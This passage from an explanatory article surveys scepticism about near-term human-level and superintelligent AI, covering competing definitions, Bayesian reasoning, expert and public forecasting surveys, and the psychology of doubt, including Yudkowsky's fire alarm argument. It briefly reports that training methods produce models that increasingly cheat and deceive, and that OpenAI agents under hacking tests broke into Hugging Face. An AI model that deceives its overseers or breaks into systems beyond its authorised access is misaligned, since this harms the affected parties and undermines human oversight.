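# Scepticism about claims that machines will soon match or exceed human intelligence

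## What is claimed, and the ways to doubt it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds machines to do tasks for which people need intelligence. Since the early 2020s, its leading systems have been language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers then usually train them further to reason, use software tools and act. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on such models. Some of the people who build these systems, and some outside researchers, expect machines to match and then surpass human intelligence within a few years. Many experts and members of the public doubt it.

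The expectation is much older than the technology. In 1964 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote of an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any human being at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. jefftk (2026), in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, went back to the paper and remarked that he had only ever seen people cite it for that one paragraph. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge later put a date on the event, which he called the Singularity. He expected it between 2005 and 2030, as the economist Noah Smith recalls in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*

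Company leaders now speak of much shorter periods. Early in 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that systems pointing towards human-level AI were "coming into view", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that the milestone could come as early as 2026 (Barfield, *Startups and academics clash*, 2025). In November 2026, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexander Wang, wrote in a post that "Superintelligence is arriving" (Common Dreams, *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*). On 1 December, Altman told a conference audience that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe (Business Standard, *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'*, 2026).

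At the start of December 2026, the newest leading model was OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. In the weekly newsletter *AI #197*, thezvi judged it intelligent but a step back in many forms of usefulness. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's AI agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes rapid gains in November tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. But when models designed evaluations for METR's staff, the staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

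### Four claims in one

The statement that superintelligence is near runs together four claims:

- Machines will match people at most intellectual tasks.
- They will go on to exceed people by a wide margin.
- Both will happen within a few years.
- Society will then change very fast.

A person can accept one of these claims and reject the next. A radiologist might expect a machine to read scans as well as she does, but doubt that it will ever far exceed the best human readers, because a scan holds only so much information about a tumour, and a reader who has extracted all of it gains nothing from being cleverer. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues more generally that what any intelligent system can do depends on knowledge of the world, which only observation and experiment can supply. Scott Alexander quotes this argument in order to rebut it in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*.

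A machine that matches human intelligence is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning that it can do most intellectual tasks about as well as people. Writers define the term differently, however. Barfield uses it for human-or-better intelligence. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) uses it for a level at which automated systems outperform humans on most tasks, and Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* uses it for AI that could replace most workers, or at least most remote workers. A system might beat people at most individual tasks and still replace hardly anyone, if nearly every job includes a few tasks at which it fails. People who agree on every fact about a model can therefore disagree on whether it is AGI.

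Superintelligence is a machine far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Brundage (2015), reviewing the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, described it as a system that "vastly exceeds human levels of intelligence in virtually all areas". Nobody has specified how large a gap counts as "vastly". The journalist Jesse Singal, in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, concedes that the term has no precise definition but thinks we seem to be approaching superintelligence anyway. Without a definition, that claim is hard to check. In The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus similarly objects that none of the executives who announced during 2026 that the singularity had begun has defined what they mean.

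The claim about society needs separate evidence, since it concerns institutions as much as machines. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that an intelligence explosion will force decisions, for instance on the rights of digital beings, far faster than human institutions can normally make them. Someone who thinks the machines will come quickly may still expect firms, courts and hospitals to take decades to reorganise around them.

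### Degrees of belief

A credence is how probable someone takes a claim to be, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Suppose, with invented figures, that a person has a credence of 0.9 that machines will someday match people, 0.8 that they will go on to far exceed people if they do, 0.6 that all of this will happen within a few years if it happens at all, and 0.6 that rapid social change will follow if it does. She finds each step more likely than not, but her credence that all four will happen is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 0.26.

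Multiplying the probabilities works only if each one is estimated as if the earlier claims were true. A sceptic who overlooks this will get too low a probability, because the claims support one another. For example, machines that far exceeded people at AI research would make both a fast arrival and fast change more likely.

Evidence enters through two further terms. A prior is the credence a person holds before considering a given piece of evidence. A likelihood ratio states how many times more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. To combine them, turn the prior into odds and multiply:

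odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose a model solves a famous problem in mathematics, and such a success is twice as probable if superintelligence is near as if it is not. Someone with a prior of 0.1 that superintelligence is near moves from odds of 1 to 9 to odds of 2 to 9, a credence of about 0.18. Someone with a prior of 0.5 moves from even odds to 2 to 1, or about 0.67. Both have reasoned correctly from the same event, yet they still disagree widely. They may also disagree about the ratio itself, and several of the doubts below amount to the claim that an impressive result is nearly as probable if superintelligence is far off.

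### What the doubts target

Doubt based on the record of such predictions is an argument for a low prior. People have forecast thinking machines for generations, and Singal notes that AI lagged for decades behind what some futurists had predicted. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026) makes the more general point in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*: "Crazy things rarely happen." The largest and fastest transformation in history should therefore start with a low credence. How low matters a good deal, because a person who starts at 0.01 needs evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 99 to reach even odds, while a person who starts at 0.1 needs a ratio of only 9. A sceptic with a low prior still has to look at the evidence.

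Other sceptics doubt the method. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the news agency AFP in early 2025 that the field would not reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs" (making large language models bigger). Barfield's report also cites a survey in which most of the AI researchers who answered took much the same view. Bostrom, who is not a sceptic about superintelligence, points out that today's systems do not keep learning as they work. He told Business Insider that using one is like having a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". Someone who doubts the method may still expect AGI soon by some other means, and LeCun's word "just" leaves open the possibility that language models could get there with something added.

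A more philosophical objection is that intelligence is not a single quantity. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, professors at the University of Sydney, hold that there is "no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing". In The Week's summary of their argument, machines vastly exceed people at some tasks and fail at others that any child can do, so the question of which is more intelligent has no answer. On this view, we learn about mathematics and little else even from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that an Anthropic mathematician announced in November 2026 after working with Claude. Pinker also rejects the idea of a single quantity. Alexander's reply to him is that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the sequence will pass human beings.

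Alexander does not give enough support for that answer. Successive models are easy to rank because each beats the last at nearly everything, but models can keep improving overall forever and still stay below people at a particular ability if progress on it levels off. To judge whether any important ability will level off, we have to measure each one separately, because the definition of intelligence does not settle the question.

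The next group of sceptics questions the link between benchmark scores and useful work. Benchmarks, the main way researchers compare models, are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Timothy B. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that most benchmark tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to verify. In an office, by contrast, the goal may shift halfway through a project, the task may depend on other people, and colleagues may disagree afterwards about whether anyone did it well. This gap has misled people before. By 2018, according to Second Thoughts, language models had beaten humans on a reading comprehension benchmark but were still useless for most purposes. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the gap misleads people now. He compares forecasts built on benchmarks with data from inside OpenAI and Google, and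 finds that the models manage much shorter tasks in real research than the forecasts imply. He accepts that the models are improving, and his comparison bears most directly on the claim that they will match or exceed human intelligence within a few years.

The last claim is that the loop Good described, now called recursive self-improvement, will take hold: AI systems will build better AI systems, so that progress feeds on itself. Here too, part of the argument depends on the definition. OpenAI applies the term to any process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI, while the Indian Express reserves it for a system that designs and develops its own successor with no human intervention. Nobody has shown the strict version. The loose version has plainly begun, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is largely about how far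 it has gone at one company. Sceptics mostly accept this but doubt that it will lead to runaway progress. Noah Smith, in his summary of the debate, lists their reasons: AI still automates only short stretches of the research process, ideas get harder to find, and each further gain takes more computing power and money than the last. If improvements become harder to make faster than the systems become better at making them, the loop slows down even though each round produces a better system.

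### Never, not soon, and not dangerous

Few sceptics think that machines could never match people. One who apparently rules out superintelligence is Marcus Hutchins, the security researcher who found the switch that slowed the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017. Liron Shapira (2026), in *Top Cybersecurity Expert Calls AI Doomers “F\*\*king Stupid”*, reports that Hutchins does not believe it is physically possible. But Shapira is an opponent whom Hutchins had refused to debate, and the report gives no argument for the belief. Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer and a sceptic himself, began his account of the case for superintelligence, Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), with the premise that thinking minds exist. If a brain is a physical thing that thinks, then at least one arrangement of matter can think, and anyone who says that machines never could has to explain why. The premise gives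 less support to the claim that machines could exceed people, since no example of a vastly superior mind exists.

Doubt about timing is far more common. Marcus does not expect the singularity in this decade. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, told AFP that it would take "a long time, if ever" for computers to match human intelligence, which leaves open whether it will happen at all. Evidence of rapid progress counts against the claim that it will not happen soon, but someone who thinks physics makes it impossible can discount that evidence until such a machine exists.

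Whether such machines would be dangerous is a separate question from when they will arrive, but people often confuse the two. For example, Pinker offered his arguments as reasons why AI might not be so dangerous, but Alexander answers them under the heading "Four Arguments Against Superintelligence". Paul Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues for the two claims separately. He argues that AI will soon speed up AI research, and he bases his view that people could lose control on different evidence, about training methods that produce models which increasingly cheat and deceive. One can also accept the forecast without the alarm, as Altman does when he talks of a "new renaissance". Kersting doubts human-level AI but worries about present systems that discriminate against people.

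Some critics object to the whole framing of the debate. Prospect's essay *We're all going to die, but not from AI* protests at how far the industry has set the terms, and in it the linguist Emily Bender complains that the news media put critical voices in a "sceptics box". Her complaint about the coverage may well be fair, but it has no bearing on when AGI will arrive.

### Direction and speed

Williams, whose essay appeared on 22 November 2026, calls his position "responsible AI scepticism". He disputes what he calls the superintelligence perspective, which holds that AI will automate most of the work of improving AI within a few years, that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than the most capable humans, and that these systems will transform the world very soon afterwards. He says each part combines a view about where AI is heading with a view about how fast and how far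 it will go, and his scepticism is about the speed and scale. He expects slower self-improvement, more uneven and less powerful superintelligence, and more gradual effects on the world than proponents of the perspective do.

A responsible sceptic, in his sense, faces up to what the systems already do. Such a sceptic doesn't dismiss them as fancy auto-complete, confidently predict that progress is about to hit a wall, or assume that human abilities rest on something mysterious that no machine could copy. He counts Pinker and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan as responsible sceptics. Though a sceptic himself, he concedes that none of the arguments for doubt that he knows of is a knockdown argument. He concludes that a responsible sceptic has to allow that the believers might be right, and that governments and the public should give that possibility heavy weight. He also concedes that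 even the strongest of the arguments do not refute the claim that machines are heading towards human-level intelligence.

The distinction between direction and speed fits most of the doubts well. Naam's figures and the diminishing returns in AI research are about speed. Riemer and Peter's objection fits less easily, because if there is no single scale of intelligence, it is unclear what moving towards superintelligence would mean. Williams's word "uneven" covers only part of their objection. Agreement on direction also means less than it seems to, because a forecast with no date can never fail, and a government that expects AGI in two years has different things to do from one that expects it in thirty.

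Still, doubt about when such machines will arrive is a poor reason to ignore the possibility. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a programme on the future of AI at Cambridge, told AFP that Altman and Amodei may be too optimistic about timing but that people should plan anyway, as they would if there were a chance of aliens arriving by 2030. How much planning is justified depends on how likely the outcome is, and sceptics and believers still disagree widely about that.

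## What surveys of experts and the public show

In most surveys, the typical AI researcher expects machines to match people this century but not within the next few years. The predicted dates vary so much between surveys that both sceptics and believers can cite one that supports their view.

The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which has polled researchers who publish at the leading AI conferences and journals since 2016. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, presents the fourth round, conducted in December 2024. Respondents estimated when there would be a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", defined as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined answer was 2042. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report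 on the survey, gives the earlier answers as 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. The estimate is now 19 years earlier than in 2016, and 12 years of that shift came between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4.

AI Impacts also asks when machines will be able to do every occupation. In the 2024 round, the 50% date for this was 2098. The gap between the dates for all tasks and all occupations was even wider in the 2023 round. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that round's dates as 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations.

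The two dates seem inconsistent. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that did every task better and more cheaply than people could also do every occupation, and the second date should be no later than the first. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey do not know why the gap is so large, though they think differences in definition and wording explain part of it. Perhaps respondents took "task" to mean a separate exercise of the kind computers already do, but on reading "occupation" thought of a nurse or a site foreman, with all the odd jobs and responsibilities of the post.

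The headline figure is usually the earlier one. AI Impacts acknowledged in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) that its headline date left out the answers about occupations and that this biased the result. Anyone who quotes either 2042 or 2098 as the view of AI researchers has therefore chosen between two answers.

### Other surveys of experts

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its experts include computer scientists, economists and people from the AI industry. It also polls superforecasters, who have a record of accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments, and a sample of the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers collected between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Panelists first gave the probability that more than half of the panel would agree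 before 2100 that AGI exists. They then gave the year they expected this to happen, if it happened at all.

The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. It also has to cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80% probability that the panel would agree before 2100, and a median year of 2050 if it did. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

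These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. If there is an 80% chance of that, and a 50% chance, on that assumption, that it arrives by 2050, then the overall chance by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The experts' 25% date was 2039, which gives an overall chance of 20% by then. Their 75% date was 2065, which gives 60%, so the overall chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate, because the median answers to two questions need not come from the same person. The institute's next two surveys asked about the risks of AI and then about its benefits, as it explains in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

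In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) published a report on the future of AI research by a panel of experienced researchers. In an accompanying survey of 475 people, 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI, as TechSpot reported. Sceptics may cite this survey more readily than any other, and Barfield cited it beside LeCun's remark about language models. Respondents were not asked for a date, and the question covered all current approaches to AI, including ones that do not use language models.

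Some researchers doubt current methods and still expect AGI soon. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian press report, gives the results of an October 2026 poll by the online publication Cybernews of 103 people who had published or contributed to AI research. In the poll, 22.3% said AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. Yet 52.4% said that reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough. These groups add up to more than 100%, so at least 18% of respondents must have said both that AGI exists or is at most five years away and that it needs a breakthrough. Answers about superintelligence were more cautious: 5.9% said it exists, 20.6% expected it in six to ten years, and 12.7% thought it may take more than 25 years.

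Forecasts on Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit predictions, fall between these results. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that, as of February 2026, the site's nearly 2,000 forecasts averaged a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033.

| Survey | Who answered, and when | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* | 2,778 researchers, October 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 50% by 2047 |
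| Same survey | Same survey | Machines can do every occupation | 50% by 2116 |
| AI Impacts | 1,580 researchers, December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2042 |
| Same survey | Same survey | Machines can do every occupation | 50% by 2098 |
| AAAI | 475 people, mostly academics, published March 2025 | Scaling current approaches produces AGI | 76% say unlikely or very unlikely |
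| Metaculus, in 80,000 Hours | Nearly 2,000 forecasts, February 2026 | An AI system meets four set conditions | 50% by 2033 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI experts, April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Same survey | Superforecasters, April–May 2026 | Same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Cybernews, in Playtech | 103 researchers, October 2026 | AI does a wide range of intellectual tasks as well as a well-trained person | 46.6% say it exists or will within two years |

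### Why the dates differ

A more demanding definition should give a later date. This may partly explain the Cybernews result, because a system can handle a wide range of intellectual tasks and still fail at many others. But definitions cannot explain why the LEAP experts gave a later date than the researchers in the AI Impacts survey. LEAP's definition of AGI excludes physical work, allows the system to fail at up to a tenth of the tasks in a job, and lets it cost more than a human worker. AI Impacts asked about machines doing every task more cheaply than human workers. LEAP's test was easier in these respects, and its survey took place more than a year later, yet its experts' median was eight years further off.

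Part of the explanation may be that LEAP asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which could be years after it is built. It is also unclear which criterion the panelists used, because a footnote in the institute's summary instead describes AGI as a system that beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

The two surveys also reached different people. LEAP includes economists, while AI Impacts invited only researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. It sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%, and then removed people it had invited by mistake. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about their field. However, the AI Impacts team thinks its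 sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less at those venues.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 and found the academics more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. Twenty-five interviews are too few to establish how large the difference is. If academics are generally more sceptical, the AAAI survey's sample may lean towards later dates, because 67% of its respondents worked in academia, according to The Decoder.

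The Cybernews poll is too small to be strong evidence. Only 23 respondents said that AGI already exists, and the poll's margin of error would be about eight percentage points even if its sample were random.

Some of the results are also old. When AI Impacts published its latest survey, the answers were more than 18 months old, and the respondents had seen none of the models released in 2025 or 2026. A question that LEAP asked twice gives some idea of how much difference such a delay makes. Panelists predicted how important AI would be by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, the writer Nate Silver's ranking of technologies by their effect on society. Electricity, a "technology of the century", is at level 8. Over nine months the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while about three quarters of participants stayed within one point of their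 first answer.

Newer forecasts do not always give earlier dates. In 2020, the Metaculus forecast put AGI about 50 years away. The forecast date has since come much closer, but 80,000 Hours notes that it became two years later over the year to February 2026. The LEAP results suggest that AI Impacts would get a somewhat earlier date than 2042 if it repeated its survey today, though the Metaculus forecasts are a reason for doubt.

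### Is the public more sceptical?

The public is more sceptical than people who work at AI companies, and usually more so than independent experts. Portfolio reports that the public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of LEAP's forecasts. For example, the experts expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median forecast was 10%. The institute reweights LEAP's public sample to match the American population, but the sample consists largely of people who had taken part in earlier research and may follow the subject more closely than most.

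One of the clearest differences between the groups concerns METR's time horizons, which measure the length of software task a model completes at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. LEAP asked when a model would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person eight hours or more. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. All three groups nearly agreed about the end of 2026, with medians of between 3 and 3.5 hours. The public expected the increase from 3 hours to 8, which is fewer than one and a half doublings, to take about ten years.

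A survey by Anthropic shows a similar pattern. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 39% of American adults expected AI to be able to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2030, compared with 91% of the company's staff. According to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*, the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults in August 2026, and 1,334 staff answered an internal poll. When Morning Consult surveyed another 7,613 adults in September, the share of adults who expected this had risen to 44%.

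Anthropic staff and the public largely agreed about what AI can do now. According to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030*, an Italian press report, about a quarter of each group thought that present systems could already design, run and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would. But nine in ten staff expected AI to be able to do this by 2027, compared with 38% of the public. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how fast AI will improve, although between 19% and 40% of the public, depending on the task, said that AI would never be able to do it, compared with at most 2% of staff.

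Anthropic's staff are hardly neutral judges, since they work for a company that sells AI and whose value depends on what people expect of it. They also use AI constantly, and among the public too, people who use it more seem to expect more of it. 56% of Americans who regularly use AI at work expected it to manage at least seven of eight listed tasks by 2030, compared with 28% of those who had never tried it. The survey does not show whether using AI raises people's expectations or whether people with high expectations are more likely to use it.

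Ezra Karger of the Federal Reserve and his colleagues presented three scenarios for AI progress by 2030 to 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 top forecasters ("superforecasters") and 401 members of the public. According to the investment newsletter *How fast is AI going to develop?*, the superforecasters were somewhat more sceptical of rapid progress than the AI specialists or the public. The differences between the groups were small, and people within each group disagreed a great deal.

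Readers can easily misinterpret results of this kind. Pethokoukis (2026) writes in *Transformative AI Faces an Untransformed Economy* that about 80% of each group thought the world at the end of 2030 would look much like the world of 2026. The study asked people for probabilities, so the figure may be an average probability. If everyone gave little change an 80% chance, they would all see a 20% chance of something bigger, which is different from one person in five expecting a transformation.

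The Forecasting Research Institute made a related mistake with LEAP. It asked people what share of panelists would, in 2030, choose each of three scenarios as the closest to reality, but it first reported the answers as the probability of each scenario. It has since corrected the report.

YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans for Anthropic in November and December 2025, and about 75% rated current AI at least as good as humans at research, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs*. Many respondents may have understood "research" as looking things up, which is much easier than making a discovery.

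Polls about whether people like AI do not measure how soon they expect AGI. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that an index of American sentiment about AI stood at 42 out of 100 in October 2026, which is more negative than positive. Worldwide, 59% of people in 2025 thought AI products offered more benefits than drawbacks, up from 55% a year earlier, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). People can dislike AI precisely because they expect it to become powerful. In the survey by Sacher and colleagues, those who thought AI would do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment.

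### How much weight expert opinion deserves

Surveys are good evidence of what experts believe, and they contradict some common claims. Researchers do not agree that AGI is a few years away, but more than a few serious researchers think it might be. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the combined forecast gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027.

It is harder to judge how much the respondents' opinion should change anyone else's, because nobody knows how much more likely they would be to hold it if it were true than if it were false. Researchers know how the systems work and where they fail, which is a good reason to give their views some weight, but that does not mean they can predict what people will invent next. The 1,580 answers are also not independent pieces of evidence, because the respondents read many of the same papers and use many of the same models.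 If those papers are misleading, most of the respondents will be wrong in the same direction.

The effect of wording is another reason for caution. Changing "tasks" to "occupations" moves the date by 56 years, which is more than the difference between many sceptics and many believers. Respondents probably have no settled forecast, and their answers depend partly on how the question is worded.

How the dates have moved also affects how much to trust them. Someone who expects to give an earlier date next year should give the earlier date now. The AI Impacts date has moved earlier in every round since 2016, which may mean that researchers have been slow to take new evidence into account. Four surveys are too few to be sure, and a steady run of surprises would produce the same pattern.

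A median also doesn't show how uncertain each person is. The LEAP experts' 25% and 75% dates, 2039 and 2065, are 26 years apart, even assuming that AGI comes before 2100. An expert with these views would not be very surprised by AGI in 2038, so reporting that she simply predicts 2050 would be misleading.

More discussion does not seem to bring technologists and economists closer to agreement. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) notes that they remain far apart on how much AI will change the world, even when they have an incentive to find common ground, and suggests that they may differ more in their starting beliefs than in their beliefs about AI. If so, the average answer in a survey of both groups depends heavily on how many of each it includes.

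## Why people doubt: psychology, trust and interests

If technologists and economists differ mainly in their starting beliefs, it helps to know where those beliefs come from. A reason for doubt counts against the claim, such as a task at which models keep failing. A cause of doubt is whatever leads a person to doubt, and it may have little to do with the evidence. A translator might doubt that machines will soon match people because she has found mistakes in their translations, or because she would hate to lose her profession. Anyone can check the mistakes, but her fear of losing her profession would explain her doubt without being evidence for it.

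### Psychological causes

People tend to underestimate exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor in each period. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every six months reaches 1,024 after five years. Someone who sees it rise from 1 to 2 in the first six months, and expects it to keep adding 1 every six months, will predict 11. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey of doubts about the dangers of AI, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) attribute some of the doubt about AI progress to this tendency.

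The public's forecast of METR's time horizons implies one doubling about every seven years, which is very slow by the standards of the field. This may be an example of people underestimating exponential growth, but someone who understands such growth well could give the same forecast if she expected the trend to stop. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote a sceptic who makes this argument: "no exponential [growth] is forever". Showing that people have poor intuitions about exponential growth does not refute it, because how long the growth lasts depends on chips, money and ideas.

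Some people reject the claim because it sounds absurd. In a 2017 article reprinted in *AI and the Singularity*, Braga and Logan report that when they first heard of the Singularity they "immediately sensed that it was wrong". They think that believers also rely on intuition, and that intuitions differ because people have different emotional needs. Yampolskiy's survey *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) collects terms that critics use for worries about AI, including "crypto-religious", "magical thinking" and "Terminator-like fantasies".

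Huge transformations are rare, so it is reasonable to doubt a prediction of one at first, and Williams starts from a low credence for this reason. But it is a mistake to count the strangeness twice, first by starting from a low credence and then by dismissing each new result because it points to a strange conclusion. Someone who reasons like this will never reach even odds, however much evidence there is.

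A third possible cause is that people tie their worth to their intelligence. Seth Baum, director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, suggests in a passage Yampolskiy quotes that superintelligence could threaten people's self-worth more than most technologies do, because it may be hard to feel capable when a computer is about to supersede you. For some people, he writes, this could be a significant reason to reject information about superintelligence "even if that information is true". He also says that people are more receptive to threatening information after something strengthens their sense of self-worth. The idea is a plausible guess until someone tests it, for example by giving some sceptics such a boost, showing them and a second group the same evidence about AI, and comparing how far each group's views move.

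Braga and Logan come close to the attitude Baum has in mind. They hold that imagination and curiosity are uniquely human, and that a computer cannot be curious because it has no emotions. They may well have wanted this to be true, but it is also an argument that can be judged apart from their motives. One weakness is that they describe computers as following a programmer's logical steps one at a time, whereas nobody writes out the steps by which a language model composes a sentence.

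People also judge AI by its silliest errors. A chatbot that names an event of 2025 as a cause of something that happened in 2024 can seem too stupid to be close to human intelligence. An adult who made that mistake would probably be poor at mathematics as well, but a system with uneven abilities could make it and still be good at mathematics. Experts also judge AI this way. Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, noted that heads of AI laboratories often cited their daily experience of how stupid the systems were as grounds for thinking AGI far away.

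The opposite error is to judge AI by its most impressive achievements. Yudkowsky, who is deeply worried about superintelligence, points out that the first impressive tasks a machine masters will tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated. The victory of IBM's Deep Blue over the world chess champion in 1997 mostly showed that a computer could play superb chess without any general ability.

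People who know only a free version have a related problem, because companies often keep their strongest models for paying customers. This may partly explain why, in the survey by Sacher and colleagues, regular users expected more of AI than people who had never tried it.

### The fire alarm argument

Yudkowsky's essay is mainly about a social cause, the fear of looking foolish. It starts with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley asked students to fill out a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. Yudkowsky attributes this to each student trying to look calm while checking how the others were reacting.

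A fire alarm lets people leave a building without losing face, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. It does this even though it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door. Yudkowsky argues that there will never be such an alarm for AGI, because people will be able to dispute every sign that it is near. He expects researchers to call it imminent only when they can see how to build it with their present tools, when their own work stops feeling difficult, or when a machine impresses them in conversation as a person would. By then, he thinks, it will be nearly here or here already. Even insiders can be badly wrong about timing. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they achieved it two years later.

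Yudkowsky suspects that social pressure also distorts surveys. In the first AI Impacts survey, researchers who were asked when machines could do every task said 44 years, while those asked about every occupation said 121. He attributes the gap partly to a sense of which answer is respectable. A commenter on his essay offered another explanation. The second group had first answered questions about particular occupations, and people who want to be consistent will give a later date for all occupations than for any one of them. Another commenter confirmed the order of the questions. If later rounds kept that order, it may also help explain the 56-year gap in the latest one.

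Another reader observed that people obey fire alarms partly because schools drill them from childhood. Perhaps researchers could agree on a milestone in advance and practise responding to it. A more serious weakness in the analogy is that the students could see real smoke, while the dispute over AGI is about whether there is any sign of danger. The experiment shows that people may keep quiet about a danger they have noticed, but not that people who are calm about AGI have noticed one.

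Much of what happened up to the end of 2026 fits Yudkowsky's prediction that no event would settle the matter. The explainer *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* lists achievements that many people once expected to signal AGI, such as winning at Go, passing a Turing test and driving cars. It notes that machines have managed them all, yet most people did not conclude that AGI was imminent. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Marcus called it "a drill" in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*. He wrote that a person at OpenAI had launched it and that the company's ordinary safeguards or a physical firewall would have prevented it. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November did not produce agreement either.

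Yudkowsky was less accurate about what people would dare to say. He thought that even shortly before the end, when the signs were blatant, people could respectably say only that AGI might be ten or fifteen years off. By 2026 it had become respectable, without an alarm, to give much earlier dates. The heads of large companies did so openly, as did many researchers in the small Cybernews poll.

Believers can reply that the signs are now blatant, as Yudkowsky said they would be near the end, and sceptics can reply that companies now use alarm as advertising. The theory is compatible with both replies. Yudkowsky more or less accepts this, since he holds that things look the same to most people whether a breakthrough is two years away or fifty. If he is right, continuing disagreement is not evidence that AGI is either near or far off. The argument does defeat the common policy of waiting until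 everyone agrees before doing anything.

### Who gains from bold claims

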